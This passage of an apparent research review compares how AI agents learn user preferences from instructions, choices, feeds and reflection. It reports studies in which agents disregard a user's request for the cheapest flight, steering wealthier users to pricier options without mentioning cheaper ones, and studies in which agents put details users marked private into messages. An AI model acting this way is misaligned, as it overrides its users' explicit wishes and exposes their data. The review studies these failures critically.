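Multiplying the second inequality by four gives u(30) < 0.8 u(40), which contradicts the first. Participants could show up to four reversals of this kind. Among those who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal was associated with a drop in match rate of 4.1 points for the agent given the prompt and 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that participants who showed reversals have more complicated preferences, which their choices reflect without the participants having to describe them.

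Participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% chose the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly different from chance. Most participants (82%) chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were inaccurate. If Ruth had to choose on a settings page whether her agent should learn from her instructions or her behaviour, her choice might therefore be a poor guide to which would predict her better. She could still have a good reason to choose the instructions, because she can read and change them.

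### Why a better prediction may not be a better account of what someone wants

Ellis and Huang score agents on how well they predict participants' later choices, so the experiment cannot show that choices express what people want better than words do. If a participant misreads small probabilities in both sets of lotteries, the agent given her choices will repeat the misreading and score well. If she writes that she wants the highest average payment but strays from this rule whenever the arithmetic gets hard, each lapse will count against the agent given her prompt, even if she would correct the lapse as soon as someone pointed it out.

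The interpretation of the Allais result depends on whether such reversals are mistakes or reasonable attitudes to risk, which people have debated for decades. If they are reasonable, choices are most useful for people whose preferences are hardest to describe. But if they are mistakes, choices have the largest advantage for people who make the most mistakes, and the agent scores higher by copying those mistakes.

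Choices between lotteries are also fairly free of outside influence, since there is no default and no company profits from one of the answers. On Ruth's phone, where a prompt may hide the refusal button, accurate predictions would be even weaker evidence of what she wants. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or a wish to look good makes their words and choices disagree.

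A researcher could instead ask people afterwards what they think of an agent's actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a preregistered study that did this. The assistant had 18 possible actions, of which 11 were required by the task and seven went too far. At the end, participants reviewed the actions that had gone ahead and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". These ratings are closer to reflective endorsement than another round of choices would be. However, they do not cover actions the assistant did not take, so they cannot show whether a rule wrongly blocked a useful one.

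### Which signal the models follow

Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both the prompt and the choices, and looked at the questions on which the agent given only the prompt and the agent given only the choices disagreed. With Claude, those two agents disagreed on 25% of the predictions, and the agent with both sources made the same prediction as the prompt-only agent in 67% of those cases. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they disagreed on 28% of the predictions, and the agent with both sources matched the prompt-only agent in 49% of those cases.

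Each question had only two options, so whenever the two Claude agents disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They disagreed on 25% of the predictions, and the agent given the user's choices was three points more accurate overall, so it must have been right in about 56% of the disagreements. Claude therefore leaned towards the slightly less accurate source, which was what the user wrote. That counts against Claude only if the user's later choices are the right standard. If they are not, the lean could be a good thing. In any case, 56% is a weak reason to overrule someone's instructions.

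Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference arises because Anthropic's training method, which uses written principles, emphasizes users' stated goals more than OpenAI's use of human ratings does. They did not test this explanation, and the two models differ in many other ways. Whatever the cause, a user who switched from one company's model to the other could unknowingly change how much weight the model gives to what she says.

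### What people believe about their own preferences

People can also be wrong about what drives their choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, studied when office workers want an AI system to offer to draft an email. They wrote 16 scenarios that varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. For each of 15 pairs of scenarios, fifty people chose which email they would rather have help with.

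Effort was the best predictor of participants' choices, with a correlation of about 0.6 across the 16 scenarios. The correlation for urgency was about zero. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first. Urgency also appeared in 20% of the reasons they gave when choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are stressful and therefore easy to remember, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort.

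Lai and colleagues then compared simple rules for predicting the 750 choices. A rule that followed people's rankings, giving urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%, was right 57.7% of the time. Equal weights did slightly better, at 58.9%. A rule based on the observed choices, with no weight on urgency and 55% on effort, reached 61.3%. They conclude that writing assistants should learn from how people use them rather than from what people enter on a settings page.

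The evidence for this advice is thin. The 3.6-point gap amounts to 27 comparisons out of 750, and the weights of the winning rule came from the same comparisons that tested it. A machine-learning model reached 60.5% on comparisons it had not seen, which is a fairer figure. The average rankings were also close, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so the weights of 40% and 30% exaggerated the difference. Urgency may even have opposite effects for routine and new requests. People tended to want help with urgent emails more when the request was routine than when it was new, although this pattern was not statistically significant.

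The supposedly behavioural evidence was close to a survey, because participants chose between descriptions of emails and never received a draft. The study is therefore better evidence about how people explain their own choices than about words and behaviour in general. An agent might reasonably doubt Ruth's account of why she accepts some prompts and refuses others, because it may leave out a cause, as the shoppers' reasons for choosing a gift card left out the card they had started with. That is not a reason to doubt her when she says that marketers must not have her prescriptions, because she can give that instruction without understanding the causes of her behaviour.

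### Predicting which data a person will share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tried to predict permission decisions like Ruth's. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. In each scenario, the assistant had a task, such as retrieving tax details, and asked to share certain data with a tool. Participants could answer "always share", "share, but ask me next time", "don't share, but ask me next time" or "never share". Because the decisions were hypothetical, nobody gave up any data by agreeing or lost a service by refusing.

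The prediction system gave a language model a participant's past decisions, age range, education, sex and answers about privacy and AI. A second model found people who had made similar decisions and passed its most confident predictions to the language model. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9% without any of the participant's past decisions and 77.7% with decisions from one to four past queries. An agent could apparently learn much about a new user within a day or two.

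A system that always said yes would have been right 69% of the time, compared with the 85.1% above, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were permissions. Such a system would have been slightly more accurate than the model without past decisions, but it would also have shared all the data people wanted to withhold. Even with the full record, the model would have shared about 15% of the data that participants had said never to share. When it acted only on its most confident predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about three quarters of the requests to the user.

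The test also left out the difficult cases. Wu and colleagues used only "always" and "never" answers as the ground truth, and participants gave those answers to fewer than half of the requests on average. For the rest, they wanted the assistant to ask again. The correct prediction in these cases may be that the person has not made up her mind, or that her answer depends on details that will change in the next request.

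Participants also made mistakes. In a quarter of the scenarios, the researchers had the assistant request data that the task did not need. Participants shared such data 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they recognised it was not. A model trained on these answers would learn to release data that people shared only because they wrongly thought the task needed it.

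People who shared personal data in some settings and refused in others were harder to predict. One participant generally allowed sharing for smart-home, travel and health tasks but refused it for social, financial and shopping ones. The model was right about this person only 49% of the time, apparently because it applied the person's habits in one group of tasks to the other. It could easily do as badly with Ruth, who approves of her running club and objects to her pharmacy's loyalty scheme.

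In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) had agents learn from corrections. They created 100 simulated users, each with three fixed preferences about how an assistant should help, such as giving short answers that end with the main points. The user corrected the agent whenever it broke one of them. After each session, the agent wrote notes on what it had learned, which it read before the next session. The notes helped most of the models tested solve more problems with fewer corrections, and the gains were steepest in the early sessions.

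The researchers wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves, so they knew what those users wanted and avoided the problem with using later choices. However, the simulated users also always knew what they wanted and objected every time they did not get it. A real user may let a small annoyance pass, leaving the agent nothing to learn from. Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 people, who had a better experience when the agent kept notes but reported that it had trouble carrying preferences from one type of task to another.

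### Approving a message that says too much

Many designs rely on the user to check an agent's work before it reaches anyone else. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested whether people notice when a draft reveals too much. Each of the 300 participants wrote a message for one of six situations, such as posting an update for colleagues on Slack or answering a mother's question about work. They then saw an agent's version and said whether they preferred it, preferred their own, or thought both were good. The researchers didn't mention privacy until afterwards, when they pointed out the sensitive details in the agent's message and asked how harmful it would be to reveal each one.

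On average, participants' own drafts contained 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful. The messages they accepted contained 55.0% of those details, because 48% of participants preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. The figure is 38.4% if we count only those who strictly preferred the agent's version. Only about 28% of participants rejected the agent's message and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the others cited qualities such as tone or wording.

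These figures do not measure how often agents leak, because the researchers picked six cases in which the agent's message contained every sensitive detail they were studying. The messages also came from models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The findings about people are less likely to become outdated. People approve a message as a whole, so someone who likes the wording can approve a disclosure she never considered. An agent that learned from her approval would treat the disclosure as something she wanted.

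The later ratings come closer to reflective endorsement than anything in the lottery experiment, because participants could see the relevant details when they gave them. But showing participants a list of leaked details and asking about harm suggests that harm is likely, so some may have rated a detail as harmful that they would happily have sent.

A newer experiment avoids this by asking people in advance. In *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people each gave three facts about themselves that were useful for a group conversation and three that they did not want the others in it to know. An agent then spoke for them in a chat with two simulated colleagues or relatives. The agent had all six facts for a third of participants, only the first three for another third, and none for the rest.

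Every agent that had all six facts wrote at least one message containing something its participant had marked as private. Even so, 37% of these participants said afterwards that the messages had contained nothing sensitive. Most of them probably missed the leak, though some may have seen it and decided that it did no harm in that conversation. People who had to approve each message seemed no more likely to notice something sensitive, since 31 of the 50 in that group did, about the same share as overall. Of the people who noticed and could edit the messages, 89% removed at least one sensitive detail.

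The experiment also varied how freely the agent could act. The agent sent every message by itself, asked for approval every time, or asked only when a separate model flagged a message as sensitive. When the agent used private facts, people were more worried, trusted it less and were less willing to use it, but these effects were smaller when it asked only about flagged messages. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach over waiting for models that never get privacy wrong. However, they replaced 14 participants for whom the flagging had failed in certain ways, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the approach would work in practice.

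People also say they want roughly this kind of arrangement. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Many were happy for an agent to do most of the work while a person kept some oversight or the final say. But the final say protects people only if they read what they are approving, and the two experiments suggest that many people look for other things when they read.

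### Wealth inferred from an inbox

An agent with access to a user's email can draw conclusions about what she wants without any instruction or past choice. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with signs that a user is rich or poor. They created 32 fictional users, all called Alex, to cover every combination of two possible values each for finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every rich Alex therefore had a poor counterpart who was the same in the other four respects.

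The agents, built on 13 models from four families, searched a fixed list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes in computer science, and recommended five. The users' requests contained no hint of their wealth. For each model the researchers calculated the gap

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{rich}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{poor}],$$

where p is the average price of the five recommendations. The options and prices were the same for everyone, so a gap could only come from what the agent chose to recommend.

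Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to rich users in every category where they gave reliable results. The largest gaps for flights came from Claude Opus 4.8, at $198, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at $177. For insurance they were $284 and $217 a month. Larger or newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the GPT models, had a gap of only $13, even though it looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials. This shows that an agent can have this information and make little use of it.

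Rich users accounted for most of the difference. An agent with access to personal data recommended flights that cost $85 more for rich users and $51 less for poor users than those recommended by an agent that knew nothing about the user. The insurance it recommended cost $172 more for rich users and $14 less for poor users.

In some trials the agent had no profile and could learn about the user only from an inbox of ten emails. The subject lines were the same for every user, but the contents differed. For example, the email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" listed capital gains of $847,000 for a rich Alex and wages of $31,400 for a poor one. The table shows the gap in flight prices.

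| What the agent could see | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email subject lines only | $1 | −$2 | −$1 |
| Any two emails | $68 | $248 | $175 |
| All ten emails | $23 | $59 | $91 |
| The full profile | $107 | $198 | $177 |
| The profile without finances | −$11 | $4 | $17 |

All three models had a larger gap after two emails than after ten. Gemini nearly always opened the two financial emails first, and Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the other eight diluted their influence. Reading less of someone's email therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent less influenced by it.

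Hiding the financial part of the profile nearly closed the gap, but hiding any other part usually left it in place and sometimes widened it. Hiding employment, for example, raised the insurance gap for GPT-5.5 from $122 to $171 a month. A user who hid where she worked from her agent could therefore be steered more by her wealth than if she had hidden nothing.

Priyanshu and colleagues argue that using an email about a pension to pick a flight breaches contextual integrity even if the user ends up better off. This is debatable, because the framework's five parameters describe how information passes from one party to another, and here it may never leave the agent. Their argument is stronger if the terms of access include its purpose. Someone who lets an agent read her email to find a meeting time has not obviously agreed to let it estimate her budget.

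### When the user asks for the cheapest flight

If Alex says only "find me a flight", it may be harmless or even helpful for the agent's recommendation to depend on Alex's wealth. Rich people may want a better seat, and poor people may want to avoid prices they can't afford. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this, and say that their experiment, which used fictional users, cannot show whether the more expensive recommendations made anyone worse off.

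In other trials, Alex asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 for rich users and $128 for poor ones, a gap of $208. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were about $21 and $20. The models rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else, and they usually did not tell the user that a cheaper flight existed.

Personalisation alone cannot justify these results. Every user asked for the cheapest flights from the same list of prices, so knowing more about a user could not improve the answer. An agent that followed the request exactly would have recommended the same five flights to everyone. The average price of those five would have been above $91, the lowest fare, but it would have been the same for rich and poor users. General carelessness cannot explain the gap either, because it would have raised prices for both groups alike.

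The best defence of the agents is that people do not always mean "cheapest" literally. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the models interpreted "cheapest" as the cheapest option suited to what the user could comfortably afford.

But her wealth is poor evidence for that reading. A tax return shows what someone could pay, but not whether she minds changing planes. Her request is also evidence about her in particular, whereas the inference from her wealth relies on what rich travellers tend to want. She could have asked for the most comfortable flight, as users in other trials did, or expressed no preference. By the reasoning for combining signals, her choosing "cheapest" instead should have counted heavily against the guess that she wanted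 to spend more. An agent that still suspected she would pay to avoid a stop could have listed the cheapest flight first and mentioned the other flight and its price.

An agent should not always obey the latest request either. *Beyond Preference Following* (2026), a benchmark for systems that rewrite text, covers conflicts between a user's stored writing preferences and her current request. For example, someone who usually likes a chatty style may want a formal letter today. Depending on how the two relate, the right response may be to follow the stored preference, balance it against the task or set it aside. These preferences and requests both concern writing, whereas the rich Alex had never expressed a preference about flights that could conflict with the request for a cheap one.

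In another set of trials, users gave a limit instead, asking for a flight under $200. This brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A number is harder to reinterpret than an adjective, but part of the improvement is arithmetic, because an agent that respects the limit can only recommend flights between $91 and $200, which leaves little room for a gap.

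These gaps may differ in size for real users. The fictional users were either clearly rich or clearly poor, each made a single request, and no developer had told the agents to avoid profiling. Most people's inboxes contain weaker and more mixed signals of wealth, and a real user who received a $600 recommendation could ask again.

Ruth's instruction to keep her health data private is closer to "cheapest" than to "under $200". An agent that had seen her share her heart rate and sleep records could decide that by "private" she meant something looser than she said. She could leave less room for this by naming the recipients, for example by telling the agent to send her prescriptions only to her doctor and pharmacy. She would have to think of the loyalty scheme's partners before the prompt appeared, or at least write a rule that excluded them even if she hadn't.

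## Studies of feeds built on clicks, stated wishes or reflection

Social media feeds are the largest systems that learn what people want from their behavior. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Compass* that YouTube Shorts alone averages 200 billion views a day. Feeds also let researchers ask users about the same posts they reacted to. This avoids Solove's objection to studies of the privacy paradox, which was that they compare a general attitude with a particular choice. A researcher can show someone a post that an algorithm picked for her and ask whether she wants more like it.

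Mistakes in a feed usually do less harm than they would with Ruth's health data, because an unwanted video wastes only a few seconds, but disclosing her data may be impossible to undo. Feed studies can help show which signals match what people endorse, but they provide little evidence about how cautious an agent should be when it is unsure.

### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm. The version Twitter used that April predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for at least two minutes.

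The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw all of these tweets in random order and said how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author seemed, how each tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological timeline is a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see anger in both timelines, so any extra anger in the ranked one comes from the ranking.

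| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |

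If the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would mean that a tweet from the ranked timeline was angrier than one from the chronological timeline about 63% of the time.

Some users may want angry tweets, so the extra anger does not prove that the algorithm misjudged what anyone wanted. The last two rows are better evidence. Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but liked the political ones less. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site. Attention and stated wishes therefore conflicted over political tweets but roughly agreed over tweets in general, so an agent would be overcorrecting if it concluded that behaviour is worthless as evidence.

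The survey may have widened the gap. It asked users to judge the hostility of each political tweet and report their own anger, which people rarely do while scrolling. Someone who has just noted that a tweet is spiteful may be less willing to say she wants more like it. The drop in readers' opinion of the other side may be brief. Milli and colleagues cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on political hostility in general.

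### Letting users' answers do the ranking

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets per user by whether the user wanted to see more like them. Each tweet scored 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and the ten highest-scoring tweets formed a new timeline. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets. It also left readers happier, but they rated their feelings and their wishes in the same sitting, and people who dislike a tweet may report feeling worse about it for that reason.

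The drawback was that almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by readers' political opponents. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other side, which was in effect what they had asked for.

An earlier Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the opposite for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced this. One possible explanation is that people favour their own race or religion partly by reflex and disown that bias when asked, whereas they hold their political loyalties deliberately. If so, learning from what people say will remove only the biases they would disown.

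A small change to the ranking avoided much of the problem. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they instead ranked hostile tweets below others with the same score, hostile tweets became much rarer and users saw no more of their own side than before. This doesn't override anyone's stated wishes, because it only reorders tweets the user rated equally. It does bring in the designers' values, and it would have less effect with a finer rating scale, which would produce fewer ties.

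These results come from a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had picked. Users may have rejected their opponents' tweets because few of those in the pool were civil.

*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) gives another reason not to replace clicks with self-reports alone. People often know that they prefer one thing to another without knowing how they came to prefer it. Similarly, the office workers in Lai and colleagues' study misjudged why they wanted help with an email. The article recommends supplementing behavioural data with self-reports and other clues, such as search queries and how quickly people interact.

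### Recommending what people would ideally want

Nobody used the re-ranked timeline, but Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built working recommenders and tested them in a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people. One version tailored its recommendations in real time to a person's actual preferences, and the other to what that person ideally wanted. Both were personalized, so the second version recommended content that fitted each person's own ideals, not content the researchers thought would be good for them.

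The ideal version drew somewhat fewer clicks. But people felt better off with it, felt more strongly that their time was well spent, and were willing to pay more for it. A company choosing between the two versions by clicks would have dropped the one that users said was better for them.

People gave that account just after reading the recommended content. Someone may call a worthy article time well spent because she thinks it should have been, and her answer doesn't show whether she would still open such articles three months later. The large sample makes it unlikely that the difference arose by chance, but it doesn't solve either problem.

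An experiment in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) suggests that willingness to pay is a poor measure of how good a recommender is. Schleef first measured people's attitudes to risk, then had them choose from lists of lotteries with prizes of up to $10. One algorithm ordered the lists by how much each lottery was worth to the person. The other subtracted the platform's cost of providing each lottery, so it favoured lotteries that the person would like but that paid out little. After ten rounds with each algorithm, people could pay to raise their chance of getting the one they preferred for ten more rounds.

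On average, participants would pay something for the algorithm that served only them, but the amount barely depended on how much better it was for them. Ellis and Huang's participants had similar trouble when choosing which of two agents should act for them. So the payment result in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that people liked the ideal version, but weaker evidence of how much it benefited them.

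### Young adults' clicks, coins and curated feeds

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources than to posts from low-quality ones, but did not engage significantly more with the high-quality posts.

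The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with a low-quality type of post but then gave that type one coin or none. By this test, 34 of the 38 people who reached this stage had a gap. But the test is easy to meet. With ten coins, a person could give two or more to at most five of the eight types, so everyone had to give at least three types one coin or none. Even a person who thought all eight types about equally worthwhile could have shown a gap by clicking on one of them.

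Kim and colleagues wanted to ask people how they made sense of their gap, so they left out the four who had none and interviewed 20 people. Each participant built a feed from 15 posts for a fictional person, who was a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. Compared with a feed that ranked the same posts by total engagement, the curated feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top. The curated feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than random orderings did.

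The curated feeds were also about as politically mixed as the engagement feed. This seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, but the researchers had deliberately chosen a mixed set of posts, and participants were choosing for someone else, while Twitter's users were saying what they wanted to see themselves. One participant put Fox News next to CNN so that the fictional reader would not see only one kind of content. People may sincerely believe that news should be balanced and still not want a balanced feed themselves, so an agent that asks Ruth what a good feed contains may get a different answer from one that asks what she wants in hers.

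Four of the 20 built something close to an engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, because they were thinking as a platform company would. The other two wanted the feed to be educational and trustworthy but did not know which news outlets were reliable. Reflecting longer on their values would not have helped these two, because they lacked information about the sources.

### A feed that asks its user questions as she scrolls

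A preference written down once can go out of date, and the user's clicks keep pulling the feed back towards whatever holds her attention. Barua and colleagues built Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, to deal with both problems. Their example is an imaginary user, Alice, who wants more scientific fun facts and fewer video-game clips.

1. Alice types a title, such as "scientific fun facts", and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the title into a short list of the kinds of video that would count, which she can edit.
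2. Before each video reaches her, Compass collects its description and three thumbnails, has a model summarise them, and measures how closely the summary matches her list. If the match is uncertain, it asks her. When she says that she would like more videos such as one about human culture, it adds culture to the list.
3. Compass also watches for signs of regret. If Alice sits through several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it offers to create an "Avoid" preference for video games. From time to time it summarises what she has been watching and suggests other preferences.
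4. Compass removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference. When fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it searches for suitable ones and watches and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more. If that works too slowly, it inserts videos into the feed directly.

In Shirali's model, a user who wanted to correct an algorithm had to refuse songs she half-liked. Compass produces the corrective behaviour on Alice's behalf. This makes YouTube's record of what she watches less accurate, but moves its recommendations closer to what she asked for.

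The researchers recruited 15 participants for the trial through personal contacts and word of mouth. Eight used Compass. The other seven used a version that applied each preference only once, when the participant created it. They had to revise preferences and realign the feed themselves on a separate page. Each participant could complete up to five 30-minute sessions over ten days.

| Average per participant | Compass | Comparison version |
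|---|---|---|
| Videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to existing preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Background rounds of watching and liking | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, even with so few people. Seven people made only one change between them, which gives the figure of 0.14, and one of them forgot that the system existed. Of the 92 changes that Compass users made, 73 happened inside the feed. This is good evidence that people will revise their preferences when they are asked, but seldom when they have to find a settings page.

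The 49.3% is less impressive than it looks, because it counts matching videos and Compass was inserting them, so it shows that the software worked. The watch time adds some independent support, since Compass users could have swiped past the extra videos but gave them slightly more than a proportionate share of their viewing time.

How much reflection contributed is also unclear. Compass combined its questions with far more automatic correction, and the trial cannot separate their effects. Compass users' feeds matched their preferences well from the start, before most of the refinements could have had an effect. The other group's feeds then improved faster but never caught up. Compass users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither difference was significant, and they reported no greater awareness of what they were consuming. Most of the preferences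 they wrote were about topics, such as the Champions League or the history of the Beatles. Few concerned the pace of the feed or compulsive use, perhaps because the prompts appeared beside particular videos.

### Interviews that help people describe what they want

The written prompts in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment fell short because people left things out. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested whether an interviewer could fill such gaps. They asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose and topics and the qualities they wanted in a post, and rated how much each answer mattered. The rest wrote a second description by hand, with written advice to consider the same things. Everyone then compared the feeds built from their two descriptions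 side by side.

Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the feed from their first description and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and 50% of those in the first feed. Among those who got written advice instead, 33% preferred the second feed and 28% the first, which was not a significant difference.

The interview helped most when people had left out something important. One participant had asked for sports scores and highlights, and received mostly soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Ruth's instruction to keep her health data private has a similar gap, since it doesn't say from whom. But the interview could make a feed too narrow. Many of those who preferred the earlier feed complained that the new one was repetitive,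 and some answers had ruled out posts they would have enjoyed.

The interview probably also made people harder to please. It was assigned at random, and those who had been through it rated the feed from their first description lower than the other group rated theirs. They may have learned what was wrong with that feed, or the questions may have turned mild tastes into requirements. In either case, satisfaction ratings from before and after an interview are not directly comparable.

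Reflection can also go into training a model of one person's values. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people to judge whether a character in a simple apple-picking game behaved respectfully. The program showed each person a few varied examples and asked for comments. A language model then guessed which features the person was relying on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider. The person could revise her answers in response. Next, the program looked for the example τ about which it was least certain, using

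$$U(\tau) = 1 - |p_1(\tau) - p_0(\tau)|,$$

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". It asked about that example, and from then on used the whole conversation to judge new ones.

The resulting model predicted people's later judgments with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that chose examples the same way but had no dialogue reached 59%, as did a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's judgments. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. The version with dialogue again beat the one without it, by 65% to 53%, but a network trained on 30 plain choices reached 79%.

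In Blair and colleagues' second study, the dialogue took about 18 minutes on average and judging 50 scenarios took about 12, so judging 30 would take roughly seven. For the car dilemmas, making choices was quicker and more informative than talking about them. For respect, the dialogue took about twice as long as 30 judgments would have and gained nine percentage points. The nine people agreed more about the car than the 21 did about respect, and reflective dialogue may be most worthwhile where people mean different things by the same word. But Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and a newer model might learn much more from the same conversation.

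### When suggestions become preferences

An interviewer who offers examples also influences the answers. Participants in Popowski and colleagues' study often repeated the model's suggestions and sometimes copied and pasted them. The researchers conclude that suggestions help people form preferences as well as express them. In the game study, several people changed their definition of respect after the model proposed features they had not considered, and seven of the 21 participants revised their earlier comments.

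Reflection is meant to do some of this. If a person has never asked herself whether leaving rubbish in a neighbour's orchard is disrespectful, reminding her that she could care about it may improve her judgment. But the same process would let a careless or self-interested system present its own ideas as hers, and she would then confirm them.

If the dialogue changed people's judgments, that also makes accuracy harder to measure. Blair and colleagues' participants made the test judgments after the dialogue. If the dialogue drew someone's attention to orchard boundaries, she may have relied on them in the test, and a model that had read the dialogue would predict her judgments better for that reason. Part of the nine-point gain could therefore come from moving people towards the model's account of them. Testing some people before the dialogue would help separate this effect from what the model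 learned about their existing views.

Researchers could measure the influence directly with the method of the gift-card experiment. They could give the interviewer a random set of suggestions for each person and measure how much the suggestions affect the final preferences. If people who saw "avoid sarcasm" asked for less sarcasm than people who did not, the suggestion would have caused the difference. An agent could also randomize the examples it offers Ruth, or ask her an open question and record her answer before offering any.

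### Asking again after two days

Ruth gave her verdict on the data a month after she shared it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied shorter delays with a browser extension called BITE. When someone asked a chatbot about a practical matter such as shopping or travel, BITE asked them to rate the answer. Later, when an email on the same subject arrived, such as a booking confirmation, BITE showed them the old conversation and asked whether they would change their ratings.

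Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. They changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 conversations, lowering it in 32. Ratings of accuracy and clarity also mostly fell when they changed. The overall fall in trust was just significant (p = 0.045), but none of the other four changes was. If nothing had changed, five independent tests would still have a 21% chance of producing at least one result this significant, so the fall in trust is only suggestive.

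The participants' explanations are more informative. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it. Another thought more highly of an answer about a school project after reading several papers on the subject. Both had learned something relevant, and time mattered only because it gave them the chance to do so. This suggests that an agent should ask people for their opinion again when the consequences arrive. For example, Ruth could say more about the sleep tracker's "partners" on the day one of them first writes to her than on any date fixed in advance.

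Asking people the same question twice can change what they say. One participant said that the repeated surveys made them more aware of the chatbot's habit of agreeing with them. Showing someone an old answer and asking if she has changed her mind also suggests that she might have reason to. People may also judge an answer by how things turned out, even when it was reasonable at the time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate better judgment from hindsight, because they did not measure whether the answers were right.

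### Who takes part, and for how long

Many people who spend ten days with a tool for reshaping their feed probably already wanted to change it. Compass users received $80, and BITE users could earn up to $100, partly for checking in regularly. Outside such studies, Barua and colleagues note, only a small share of users on platforms that allow custom feeds ever build one. The trials are therefore better evidence of what reflection does for people who agree to it than of how ordinary users would respond to an agent that kept asking them to reflect.

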